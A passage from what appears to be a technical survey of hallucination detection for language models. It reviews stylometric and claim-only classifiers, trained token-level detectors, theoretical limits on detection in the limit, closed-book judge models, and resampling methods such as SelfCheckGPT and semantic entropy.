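A hallucination label in HADES also does not always mean that the text is false. One altered passage describes a meeting about drug and alcohol problems "for many in their community", where "many" replaced the original word "teenager". HADES labels "many" a hallucination because it reads oddly, although the sentence could well be true.

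### True and false text in the same style

People often write differently when they lie, and stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, has had some success in detecting their lies. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether it also works on language models. They used Grover, a model trained on news articles, both to write text and as the basis for the classifier.

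In the first experiment, Grover generated answers to questions about CNN articles, and people marked each answer true or false. The classifier was given the article, without the sentence most likely to contain the answer, followed by Grover's answer. After training on such examples, it was right 71% of the time, compared with 51% for always choosing the more common label. Some of this accuracy came from differences in answer length, since a classifier given only the length reached 56%. The full classifier's accuracy fell to 62% on false answers of up to ten words.

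The same kind of classifier was much better at recognising machine-written text. It separated Grover's answers from human ones 83% of the time. In another test, it was 95% accurate at identifying articles to which a language model had added a single sentence.

In the second experiment, Schuster and colleagues edited *New York Times* articles by deleting "not" or "no" in some places and inserting them in others, so humans had written almost all the text. Such an edit can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its style. Accuracy was 53% with two changes, close to guessing, and only 65% with ten.

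They also gave about 100 of the question-answering examples to two volunteers and measured their performance by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged over the true and false classes. One volunteer worked under the same conditions as the classifier and scored 0.68, compared with the classifier's 0.71. The other could look things up and scored 0.84. Two volunteers are too few to establish how well people do in general, but the difference suggests that performance was limited by missing information rather than by skill at reading style.

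Grover is an old model, and newer generators may leave different traces. But a detector that recognises machine-written text can't separate the true sentence in the Curie answer from the false ones, because the same model wrote them all.

### Judging claims without their evidence

FEVER, a widely used fact-verification dataset, provides a larger test of what a classifier can learn from a claim alone. People wrote its claims based on Wikipedia, often by altering true information, and a system has to decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient to do either. Researchers sometimes hide the evidence to test how well a classifier can predict the label from the claim's wording. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers given only the claim could compete with leading systems that read the evidence. Models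 trained on FEVER performed significantly worse on a test set that the researchers built without the wording that hinted at the label.

*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, chose the correct verdict out of three 61.5% of the time from the claim alone and 88.9% with evidence. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. With only supported and refuted claims, its accuracy was 79.1% from the claim alone and 92.2% with evidence.

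Some of the 79% accuracy without evidence may reflect knowledge, since RoBERTa's pretraining covered a great deal of text. But the paper attributes the bias to the artificial way people produced the claims, and the advantage over always giving the most common verdict nearly vanishes in datasets with fewer of the resulting cues. In *FEVEROUS* (2021), a claim-only classifier reached 58% accuracy, against 56% for always giving the most common verdict. In *AmbiFC* (2021), BERT separated supported from refuted claims with 71.7% accuracy, against 68.6% for the most common verdict.

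Gains of two or three points over this baseline show that classifiers of that generation could infer little from a claim once its wording no longer revealed the label. The classifiers may still have learned something, because accuracy can stay near the baseline even when the scores rank claims somewhat better than chance. A larger model that has learned more facts should do better.

### Trained detectors in 2026

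Recent trained detectors have higher scores, but most of those scores do not measure the detection of factual errors from text alone.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenHD, a detector that reads a question and the whole answer and scores every token, which avoids the problems of splitting the answer into claims. TokenHD was trained on GPT-4o mini's solutions to mathematics problems from three collections (Math, AceReason-Math and Big-Math), in which four other models marked the errors. It was tested on GPT-4o mini's solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks, which GPT-5 and o3 labelled.

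On one of these benchmarks, Math-500, training raised the F1 score of a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 9.9 to 63.6 out of 100, measured over the tokens of faulty solutions. QwQ-32B, a far larger reasoning model, scored 55.1, and o4-mini, which had helped to label the training data, scored 71.4. An 8-billion-parameter version of TokenHD scored 64.6, only slightly higher than the small one, but it wrongly flagged 1.3% of tokens in fully correct solutions, compared with about 5% for the smaller model.

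These results are little evidence of how well a detector would catch wrong dates. A faulty step in a calculation conflicts with the rules of arithmetic or with an earlier line, so the text itself contains much of what the detector needs. Min and colleagues concentrated on reasoning errors because they think retrieval and search can largely deal with factual ones, but a reference-free detector can use neither.

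In *Detecting Hallucinations in LLM Responses Using Token-Level Log-Probability Signals*, Eliseev and Maksimova (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.88 with a much simpler classifier. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on TF-IDF features of the prompt and answer together with the generator's token probabilities. Mistral 7B generated both the training and test answers to prompts from the OpenOrca collection. To label the answers, they used Gemma 3 12B to compare each one with a reference and combined its verdict with a measure of textual similarity.

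The token probabilities mattered more than the words, so the 0.88 is not a text-only result. It may also be too high. For each prompt, Eliseev and Maksimova kept the answers that looked most and least risky according to those same probabilities, which makes the classes easier to separate. They also describe test folds balanced by label but not grouped by prompt. If answers to one prompt appeared in both training and test data, the forest could have learned which prompts were difficult.

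In *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, Faujdar and Kadvani (2026) tested four detectors that run on a laptop, and a combination of two of them. They used HaluEval, a benchmark for which ChatGPT was asked to write plausible false answers. The combination had an AUROC of 0.873 on question answering, but on summaries all the methods scored between 0.469 and 0.574. Three of the detectors measured the similarity between the answer and a source text, and the fourth estimated whether the source implied the answer. Because all five methods used the source, neither result is evidence about detection from the text alone.

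The low scores on summaries are an unfair measure even of low-compute detectors that can read the source document. The detector that checked whether the document implied the summary read only the first 800 characters, while the median document had 3,458. When Faujdar and Kadvani had it compare each sentence of the summary with every part of the document, its AUROC rose from 0.567 to 0.683.

### Can a detector learn from true statements alone?

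Labelled errors are expensive, while mostly accurate text is plentiful. One way to exploit this is to learn what true statements look like and flag anything too different. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, use a pretrained model to turn each text into a list of numbers z. They estimate the average μ of the true texts and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how those texts vary, and then compute

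distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

A larger distance means a less typical text. The method still needs some labelled false examples to decide how large a distance is suspicious. It also depends on false claims being far from true ones, and the 1911 and 1912 versions of the Curie claim would probably be very close together.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study the problem theoretically. They represent each possible world by the set of statements that are true in it, called a "language", and list these sets as L₁, L₂, and so on. One of them, K, represents the real world. The generator's possible outputs form another set, G, and the generator hallucinates if G contains anything outside K.

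The detector receives the members of K one at a time, in an order chosen by an adversary who must eventually present them all. It can check whether a statement belongs to any world on the list, and whether the generator would produce it. After each new statement, it guesses whether the generator hallucinates. It detects hallucinations *in the limit* if, after some point, all its guesses are right.

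In their example, the statements are the positive whole numbers and Lᵢ contains the multiples of i. Let K be L₂, the even numbers. A generator that outputs multiples of 4 never hallucinates, while one that outputs multiples of 3 does, because 3 is odd. Suppose the detector has seen the true examples 4, 8 and 12. It can discard L₃, which does not contain 4. But it can never discard L₁, the set of all positive whole numbers, this way, because L₁ contains every even number. The same is true of any other set that contains all of K.

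A detector does exist for this collection, contrary to a remark by Karbasi and colleagues. It can guess that K consists of the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. Once 2 appears, the guess is right and never changes. The collection meets the condition that, as Dana Angluin proved in 1980, determines whether K can be identified. Every world L must contain a finite set of statements, its *tell-tale*, that is not contained in any world on the list that is a smaller part of L. For the multiples of i, the tell-tale can be i alone, since any world on the list that contains i contains all its multiples.

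*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) contains an example that really is impossible. One world includes all the integers, and for every integer there is another world that lacks only that one. No finite set of examples can be a tell-tale for the full set, because it always leaves out some integer.

An adversary can exploit this by listing the integers in order but skipping 7 until the learner guesses "all but 7", as a successful learner eventually must. The adversary then shows 7 and continues, skipping another integer that has not yet appeared until the learner guesses that only that one is missing, and so on. Every integer eventually appears, so K is the full set, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often.

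The first theorem of Karbasi and colleagues shows that, with only true examples, a detector that works in the limit exists exactly when K can be identified in the limit. One direction is easy. If a method identifies K, the detector can search the possible statements for one that the generator produces but K does not contain.

The argument in the other direction applies a working detector to each candidate world as if that world were a generator's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks part of K, and the detector rules out every candidate that contains all of K and something more. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests is K.

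Identification is often impossible. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) recount E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that it fails for any collection containing every finite set and at least one infinite set. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), it fails even for the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. Identification is always possible when the list of worlds is finite.

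In the second theorem, the adversary must now present every possible statement, true or false, with its correct label. Detection in the limit then becomes possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose worlds can be listed. If 7 is the missing integer, the pair "7, false" eventually appears, and the detector checks whether the generator outputs 7.

Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training with expert feedback. The support is weaker than it sounds, because the detector in the proof only looks up statements already labelled false, while a claim classifier is meant to judge new ones.

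A guarantee "in the limit" also does not cover a finite training set. It sets no bound on how many examples the detector needs and no error rate for the time before it succeeds. The detector may not be able to tell when it has succeeded, as *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) points out for identification. After seeing 4, 8 and 12, a detector using the smallest-number rule would wrongly flag a generator that outputs 2. Even after 2 appears, the detector cannot rule out that 1 will follow. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples are necessary, and whether the result still holds if some labels are wrong.

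The negative theorem doesn't settle the practical question either. It applies to detectors that only judge whether the generator ever hallucinates, and that must eventually be right whichever world on the list is real. Today's language models do hallucinate. A classifier that sometimes makes mistakes but catches most false claims in ordinary answers would be useful without meeting the theorem's standard.

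## Asking a second model to judge without looking anything up

Asking another language model whether an answer is true is much less work than training a classifier, which takes thousands of labelled claims. A model used this way is called a *judge model*, or judge. Judging is *closed-book* when the judge can rely only on what it learned in training.

### What the judge sees and how it replies

The prompt contains the question, the text to check and an instruction. For the date in the Curie answer, it might read:

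> Someone asked when Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The reply included the claim "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912". Using only what you know, decide whether this claim is true. Reply Yes or No.

A judge can also give one verdict on the whole answer. This takes less compute than checking five claims separately, but it does not locate the error. The instruction has to specify whether a single wrong detail makes the answer wrong.

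If the judge may only reply Yes or No, it has to guess when it doesn't know, and some judges nearly always guess that the answer is correct. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, 14 models graded feedback that the same 14 models had written on 366 faulty high-school Python programs. The judges accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. These rates may not hold for factual claims, which are quite different from feedback on programs.

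A probability can be more informative than a verdict. If the judge's token probabilities are available, the detector can compute

P(true) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

Otherwise, it can ask the judge several times and use the share of Yes replies.

Suppose a judge knows the answer to 80% of the questions that the generator got right and 30% of those that the generator got wrong, and always judges correctly when it knows. If the judge replies Yes whenever it doesn't know, it catches 30% of the errors with no false alarms, for an AUROC of 0.65. If it instead gives a middling probability whenever it doesn't know, the AUROC rises to 0.93, because every error now gets a middling score or lower while most correct answers get a high one.

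Real judge models give less reliable uncertainty estimates than this. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) studied the related task of finding statements that supplied documents do not support. They got AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728 from four models' probabilities of replying Yes.

The judge can also answer the question itself before it sees the answer it has to check. If the judge writes 1911 and the generator wrote 1912, the judge only has to compare the two dates. Answering first keeps the generator's date from influencing the judge's, but it also commits the judge to its own answer, even if that answer is wrong.

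### The judge's knowledge as a hidden reference

A closed-book judge in effect compares the claim with what it learned in training, which nobody can inspect and which can be wrong or incomplete. If the judge learned 1912 from a bad source, it will accept that date and reject the correct one, 1911. If it learned no date at all, it might still rule out 1850, because Curie had not been born yet, but it will find 1912 as plausible as 1911.

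We should therefore expect judges to do worse on questions they could not have answered themselves. This is not certain, because checking can be easier than answering. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise it, and checking a finished sudoku takes less skill than solving one.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 business and finance questions written by financial professionals. One pair of questions asks how an accounting standard treats short leases, and then how a particular telephone lease would affect a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing benchmark. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and three people graded each of the 1,200 responses, marking it wrong if any part was wrong. The graders reached a clear verdict on 1,036 responses.

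Five of the six models then acted as judges, marking each response correct or incorrect. Since the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong.

They measured agreement with the human graders by *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance,

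kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

A judge that agrees with people 80% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%, has a kappa of 0.6. A kappa of 0 means the judge agrees with people no more often than expected by chance.

| Judge | Own answer right, no reference | Own answer wrong, no reference | Own answer wrong, expert's answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
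| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges did much worse on questions they had answered wrongly themselves, and Phi 4 was close to chance on those questions. The fifth judge, Yi, had a drop within the margin of error. Yi judged poorly even on questions it had answered correctly, so being able to answer a question does not guarantee good judgment.

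When the prompt included an expert's answer, the same judges graded the same responses far better (last column of the table), so they had mainly lacked the correct answer. This is evidence that their errors did not come mainly from other difficulties in grading, such as long calculations, even though the questions that a judge gets wrong are presumably harder.

Some of the drop may come from judges grading their own work. Each judge graded its own response along with others, and on these questions its own response was wrong. Judges accepted their own wrong responses more often than those of other models, and the gap was particularly large when they had no reference.

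The questions in this experiment often require calculation, so the judge's success depends on reasoning as well as memory. A judge can't calculate an isolated fact such as the year of Curie's prize, so its success on such facts probably depends on what it knows at least as much as it does here. The judges are also models from 2024. Newer models can answer more questions, so there should be fewer on which they have little basis for judging.

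### When the reference is wrong

Krumdick and colleagues also had each judge use its own answer as the reference. The effect was clearest when the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same question. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on the others. When it graded one response at a time, as a detector would, the changes were too small to be conclusive. Using its own answer as the reference therefore seems to help a judge mainly where it was already fairly reliable.

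To test the effect of a wrong reference, people edited the experts' answers to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the judges was 0.46 without a reference, 0.69 with the expert's answer and 0.21 with the altered one. With a reference taken from an unrelated question, agreement was 0.50, close to the level without a reference. An answer that GPT-4o had written and people had checked worked nearly as well as the expert's, at 0.61, so a reference's correctness matters more than who wrote it. The checking is necessary because 15 of the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

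*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on four sets of factual questions. The researchers replaced the correct reference with a false one and told the judges to grade answers only by the reference supplied. For a question with the answer Gianluigi Buffon, for example, the false reference could be another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or an unrelated person drawn at random. The judges graded one answer matching the true reference and one matching the false one, so guessing would be right half the time. In some cases, a judge detected that the altered reference was wrong and graded by what it had learned in training instead.

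Many judges did not follow the instruction. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, random replacements reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 98.5% to 49.8% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.0% to 36.2%, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy fell especially far when the answer matched the false reference, because judges often rejected the answer anyway.

GPT-5 was nearly immune to this weakness, losing at most 2.8 percentage points in any of the eight combinations of question set and replacement method, although Lee and colleagues conclude that all the judges have it. The version of Qwen3 30B that reasons before replying also did much better than the ordinary version, with 85.2% against 49.3% in the SciQ test. But prompting GPT-4o to reason step by step made it do worse in that test, widening the gap between true and false references from 48.7 points to 66.2. A more direct instruction narrowed the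 gap to 34.1.

A judge that is supposed to grade by a reference should not ignore it, but the result is more encouraging for closed-book judging because it shows that many judges have knowledge strong enough to override an explicit instruction. The effect was larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, so a closed-book judge should be most useful on stable facts and less useful on recent events.

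One result fits this account less well. On questions where a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, Lee and colleagues used the judge's answer as the reference. Accuracy was about the same as with the dataset's answer. They take this as evidence that conflicts with the judge's knowledge cause the failures, but a judge with firm beliefs should have done worse with the dataset's answer, which contradicted the judge's own. Perhaps the judges had only weak beliefs about questions they got wrong, and accepted either reference.

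### Scoring an answer against several criteria

A more elaborate prompt might help the judge use its knowledge better. In *Zero-source LLM Hallucination Detection with Human-like Criteria Probing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a judge list criteria suited to the question, weight them, discuss the answer under each one and then give a score from 1 to 10. The criteria come under five headings: facts, logic, meaning, social fairness and timing. The detector runs the judge five times and averages the scores.

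In one example, the question is which country hosted the 1948 Winter Olympics, and the answer being judged is Norway. The judge weights factual grounding at 60% and temporal consistency and semantic precision at 20% each. Its explanation places the games in St. Moritz, Switzerland, and it gives the answer a score of 1.

The paper's formula defines the final score as the weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. But the judge found no problem with timing, so a weighted sum should have been above 1. The prompt's output format requires only an overall score, which need not follow from the weights. The discussion is useful to a reader because it names Switzerland, but it may not describe how the judge arrived at the score. The other criteria also contribute little here, because a judge that did not know where the games took place could not have caught the error by considering timing or precision.

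The judge is Qwen2.5 7B, which Yang and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. They took questions with known answers and had the generator produce nine more answers to each. BLEURT, a model that measures how similar two texts are in meaning, then compared each generated answer with the known one. Multiplying the similarity by 10, rounding down and keeping the result between 1 and 10 gave a target score. The training reward was

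reward = 1 − |judge's score − target score| / 9,

with no reward for a reply in the wrong format.

The test used answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B to questions from TriviaQA, SciQ, NQ-Open and CoQA. CoQA's questions are about a supplied passage, so that part doesn't test factual knowledge alone. The table gives the average AUROC over the four datasets for the new method and some of the 12 baselines.

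| Detector | What it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | the generator's view of its own answer | 0.581 | 0.558 |
| SelfCheckGPT | further samples | 0.668 | 0.730 |
| Semantic entropy | further samples | 0.732 | 0.746 |
| SAPLMA | a classifier on internal states | 0.780 | 0.795 |
| Criteria probing | the question and the answer | 0.882 | 0.896 |

Training raised the score more than the criteria did. On TriviaQA answers from Llama, self-evaluation scored 0.561, while the criteria prompt scored 0.665 before training and 0.863 after. The criteria may not account for all of the increase from 0.561 to 0.665, because self-evaluation uses the model that generated the answers and the criteria prompt uses a different one.

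Training on roughly 2,500 TriviaQA questions can't have taught the judge many of the facts it needed for the other questions. It may have learned to make better use of facts it already had, or to recognise the kinds of question the generator tends to get wrong. It may also have learned which answers BLEURT scores highly, since BLEURT supplied both the training targets and the test labels. An answer counted as correct if its BLEURT similarity to the reference answer was above 0.5.

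When Yang and colleagues instead used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to provide the training signal and the test labels, criteria probing scored 0.804 on Llama's TriviaQA answers. SAPLMA, which reads the generator's internal states, scored 0.800, so the advantage over it almost disappeared. Perplexity, the best baseline in this test under BLEURT labels, fell from 0.806 to 0.538. Matching SAPLMA is still a good result for a method that uses only text, but the first table suggests a much larger advantage.

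Training the judge requires a set of questions with verified answers and a way to compare other answers with them. Yang and colleagues describe the method as working without ground-truth labels, but this is true only at the time of checking, when it needs just the question and the answer. It also helps to train the judge on answers from the model it will check. A judge trained on Llama 3.1 8B's TriviaQA answers scored 0.789 on Qwen3 8B's answers, compared with 0.937 for a judge trained on Qwen3 8B's own answers. Someone with a transcript but no training data would have to use the untrained prompt.

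### Does the judge penalise hedging?

The wording of an answer may also affect a judge's grade. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested this with 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and New Bing to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The researchers had GPT-4o add expressions of confidence or doubt without changing the facts, and people checked the results. Five judges then graded the edited answers using the reference answers.

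GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in their plain form, but only 73.7% with a hedge. For New Bing's correct answers, the drop was smaller, from 88.9% to 82.3%. Llama 3 8B's acceptance of GPT-4's answers fell much further, from 95.0% to 47.8%, while GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of them with a hedge than without. Three people who graded a sample of 100 hedged answers were about as accurate as others who graded the plain versions.

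Hedging also made GPT-4o reject more of GPT-4's wrong answers, 88.6% instead of 82.1%, but false alarms on correct answers rose much more, from 7.3% to 26.3%. Expressions of confidence did not have the opposite effect, and most judges accepted answers with "I am confident that" slightly less often than plain statements.

A newer test found no such penalty for hedging in single answers. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) wrote 5,120 short answers to 320 questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Their judge, GPT-4o mini, was also given the reference. It accepted 99.9% of correct hedged answers and 99.8% of correct plain ones. In an earlier pilot with 80 answers, 60% of correct hedged answers were accepted, compared with 95% of plain ones. This gap disappeared after they replaced unnatural wording, particularly in Hindi.

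When GPT-4o mini compared two correct answers, one plain and one hedged, it chose the plain one in 1,276 of 1,280 pairs and never chose the hedged one. But when the hedged answer was correct and the plain one was wrong, it chose the wrong one in only 2 of 1,280 pairs.

The two studies may disagree about single answers because they used different types of hedge. Datta and Baitalik used mild phrases such as "I think" and "probably". The earlier study included "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", which a judge might reasonably read as a refusal. The studies also used different judges and questions, so this is only a guess.

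Both tests gave the judge the correct answer. A closed-book judge may not know it, and its verdict could then depend more on wording. One precaution is to remove hedges when rewriting claims, so that "I think it was 1912" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912". The detector can record the hedge separately, since hedging is itself a weak sign of error.

### Choosing a judge

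The judge should ideally be a stronger model than the generator, mainly because it can answer more questions. A high score on general benchmarks is not enough, because a model can do well on them and still be weak in the subject being judged. In the study by Krumdick and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B beat GPT-4o on the mathematics and reasoning questions (85% against 75% correct) but did much worse on the finance questions (46% against 68%). If the generator is already one of the strongest models available, there may be no better judge.

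It also makes sense to choose a judge from another model family, since models judge their own wrong answers leniently. However, models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

Any judge model needs to be tested on the subject it will judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) shows that specialised subjects can be difficult for models. Three models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber and scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Another language model also graded the exam, and its marks differed substantially from the examiners'.

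A simple way to test the judge is to collect questions on the subject with verified answers, have the judge answer them without help, and then have it grade both true and false answers to the same questions. The share of errors caught has to be reported separately from the share of correct answers accepted. If only 5% of answers are false, a judge that accepts everything is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

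If the judge can't answer many of the questions itself, a better prompt is unlikely to make up for it. Giving it verified answers may then help more than switching to a stronger judge, although the detector would no longer be reference-free. Krumdick and colleagues found that even Qwen 2.5 7B, with an expert's answer in the prompt, could judge better than GPT-4o without one.

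## Sampling several answers and comparing them

Unlike a judge model, a resampling detector does not need knowledge of the subject, because it only has to determine whether two of the generator's answers mean the same thing.

This approach assumes that a language model will repeat facts it has learned well across its answers, while its guesses will vary. The answers can differ because the model normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed.

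Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call a wrong answer of this arbitrary kind a *confabulation*. In their example, a model asked repeatedly for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They do not claim to detect errors that a model repeats in every sample, such as misconceptions from its training data.

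### SelfCheckGPT's five comparisons

SelfCheckGPT, the method of Manakul and colleagues, checks a passage sentence by sentence. GPT-3 wrote the passage at *temperature* 0, a setting that removes the randomness from the choice of tokens, and then wrote 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The detector compares each sentence of the original with each of the 20 samples and averages the results. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways of comparing them.

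BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are by comparing the vectors that an encoder assigns to their tokens. The detector finds the sentence in each sample most similar to the one being checked, averages those similarities, and subtracts the average from 1. This method is poor at catching wrong dates, since a sentence with "in 1911" scores as very similar to the same sentence with "in 1912".

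The question-answering version generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence, such as what year the prize was awarded. A second program answers them from the original passage and from each sample. The score rises with the share of samples that lead to a different answer.

The n-gram version builds a simple model of word frequencies from the samples and the original passage, and scores each sentence by its least likely word. If "1912" occurs in only two of the 21 passages, a sentence containing it looks suspicious. Single words worked better than longer sequences.

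The fourth version uses an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Let z_e and z_c be the model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction when it reads sample n followed by the sentence. Then

P(contradict) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c)),

and the sentence's score is the average over N samples,

score = (1/N) · Σ P(contradict | sentence, sample n).

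The formula ignores the "neither" category, so its result can be misleading when a sample doesn't mention the date. Suppose the model gives that sample raw scores of 5 for neither, −1 for contradiction and −2 for entailment. These scores make "neither" almost certain, but the formula still returns a contradiction probability of 0.73.

The last version prompts a language model with a sample and asks whether it supports the sentence. A Yes counts as x = 0, a No as 1 and any other reply as 0.5, so that

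score = (1/N) · Σ xₙ.

Here is how this might go for the claim that Curie won the chemistry prize in 1912, with five invented samples.

| Date in the sample | Verdict on the 1912 claim | x |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 | supported | 0 |
| 1912 | supported | 0 |
| 1911 | contradicted | 1 |
| "shortly before the First World War" | unclear | 0.5 |
| 1910 | contradicted | 1 |

The mean is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The claim that she was born in Warsaw would score 0 if all five samples agreed with it, so the detector would rank the wrong date as more suspicious. In practice, the fourth sample might well get a No, which would raise the date's score to 0.6. GPT-3 replied with a plain Yes or No 98% of the time, so the value of 0.5 for other replies was rarely needed.

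### How SelfCheckGPT scored

In a 2023 study, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, mostly people. They avoided very obscure subjects by choosing from the longest fifth of the articles in a collection called WikiBio. Human annotators labelled 27% of the generated sentences accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% entirely made up. When annotators disagreed, the study used the worse label. For the 201 sentences with two annotators, Cohen's kappa was 0.75 for accurate against inaccurate and 0.60 for all three labels.

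The first two columns of scores give the area under the precision-recall curve. The middle column is for a harder task, finding the made-up sentences in passages that were not entirely false. The last column gives the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the average score for a passage and the human ratings.

| Detector | Any false sentence | Made-up sentence, harder task | Correlation for passages |
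|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities (average) | 83.2 | 38.9 | 57.0 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 40.1 | 61.1 |
| Least likely single word | 85.6 | 41.0 | 64.7 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 45.2 | 74.1 |
| Prompting | 93.4 | 53.2 | 78.3 |

The entailment and prompting methods were clearly the best at finding false sentences, and both beat GPT-3's own probabilities. Word counting did surprisingly well given how little compute it needs. On the harder task, even prompting was far from reliable.

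Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. Prompting then scored 93.6 for detecting any false sentence, practically the same as with samples, so samples worked nearly as well as the article for separating mostly false material from accurate material. On the harder task of picking out the made-up sentences in a mixed passage, prompting scored 65.3 with the article and considerably lower with samples. A mixed passage is probably closer to what a current model produces.

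### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues' main version of semantic entropy uses token probabilities, but they also give a three-step "discrete" version that needs only text.

1. Ask the generator the same question N times.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares. If group c contains n_c answers,

   entropy = −Σ (n_c / N) · log(n_c / N).

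The detector puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. For example, it groups "1911" with "She won it in 1911" but not with "1912". It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

Suppose that six of ten answers give 1912, three give 1911 and one gives 1910. The entropy is

−(0.6 · log 0.6 + 0.3 · log 0.3 + 0.1 · log 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats

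Nats are the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. Ten answers that agree give an entropy of 0, and ten different answers give log 10, or about 2.30 nats.

SelfCheckGPT scores a particular statement, while semantic entropy scores the whole set of answers the generator gives to a question. In this example, a statement that the year was 1912 conflicts with four of the ten samples, so a SelfCheckGPT-style score would be 0.4. A statement that it was 1910 conflicts with nine and would score 0.9. The entropy is 0.90 nats in both cases. Entropy can indicate that the question is difficult for the generator, but it doesn't show whether a particular answer is common or rare among the samples.

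Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, Google searches, life sciences and simple mathematics. Each model answered each question once at temperature 0.1, and GPT-4 compared that answer with the reference. They computed the entropy from ten more answers generated at temperature 1.

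Semantic entropy computed with token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, and the text-only version performed similarly. Ordinary entropy, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, scored 0.691, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states scored 0.687. Janiak and colleagues found somewhat lower scores for semantic entropy, from 0.71 to 0.77, in their comparison with answer length.

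### Checking claims inside a longer text

Resampling a whole biography creates variation unrelated to errors, because one version might mention Curie's birthplace where another describes her doctoral thesis. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim back into questions. For the claim that Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912, a language model might write "In what year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?" The generator answers each question three times, and the detector computes the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. If the new answers are 1911, 1911 and 1912, the four items split evenly between the two years and the entropy is 0.69. The claim's score is the average entropy over six such questions.

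"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tests a text-only version of semantic entropy on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. Of 150 claims, 45 were false. The method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, whether or not the prompt first showed GPT-4 its other answers. Most of the method's mistakes came from the step that writes questions about each claim, because the questions often missed the claim's point.

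Checking a claim with six questions and three answers to each question takes 18 further answers. A one-paragraph biography contains about seven claims, so checking it takes roughly 130 answers.

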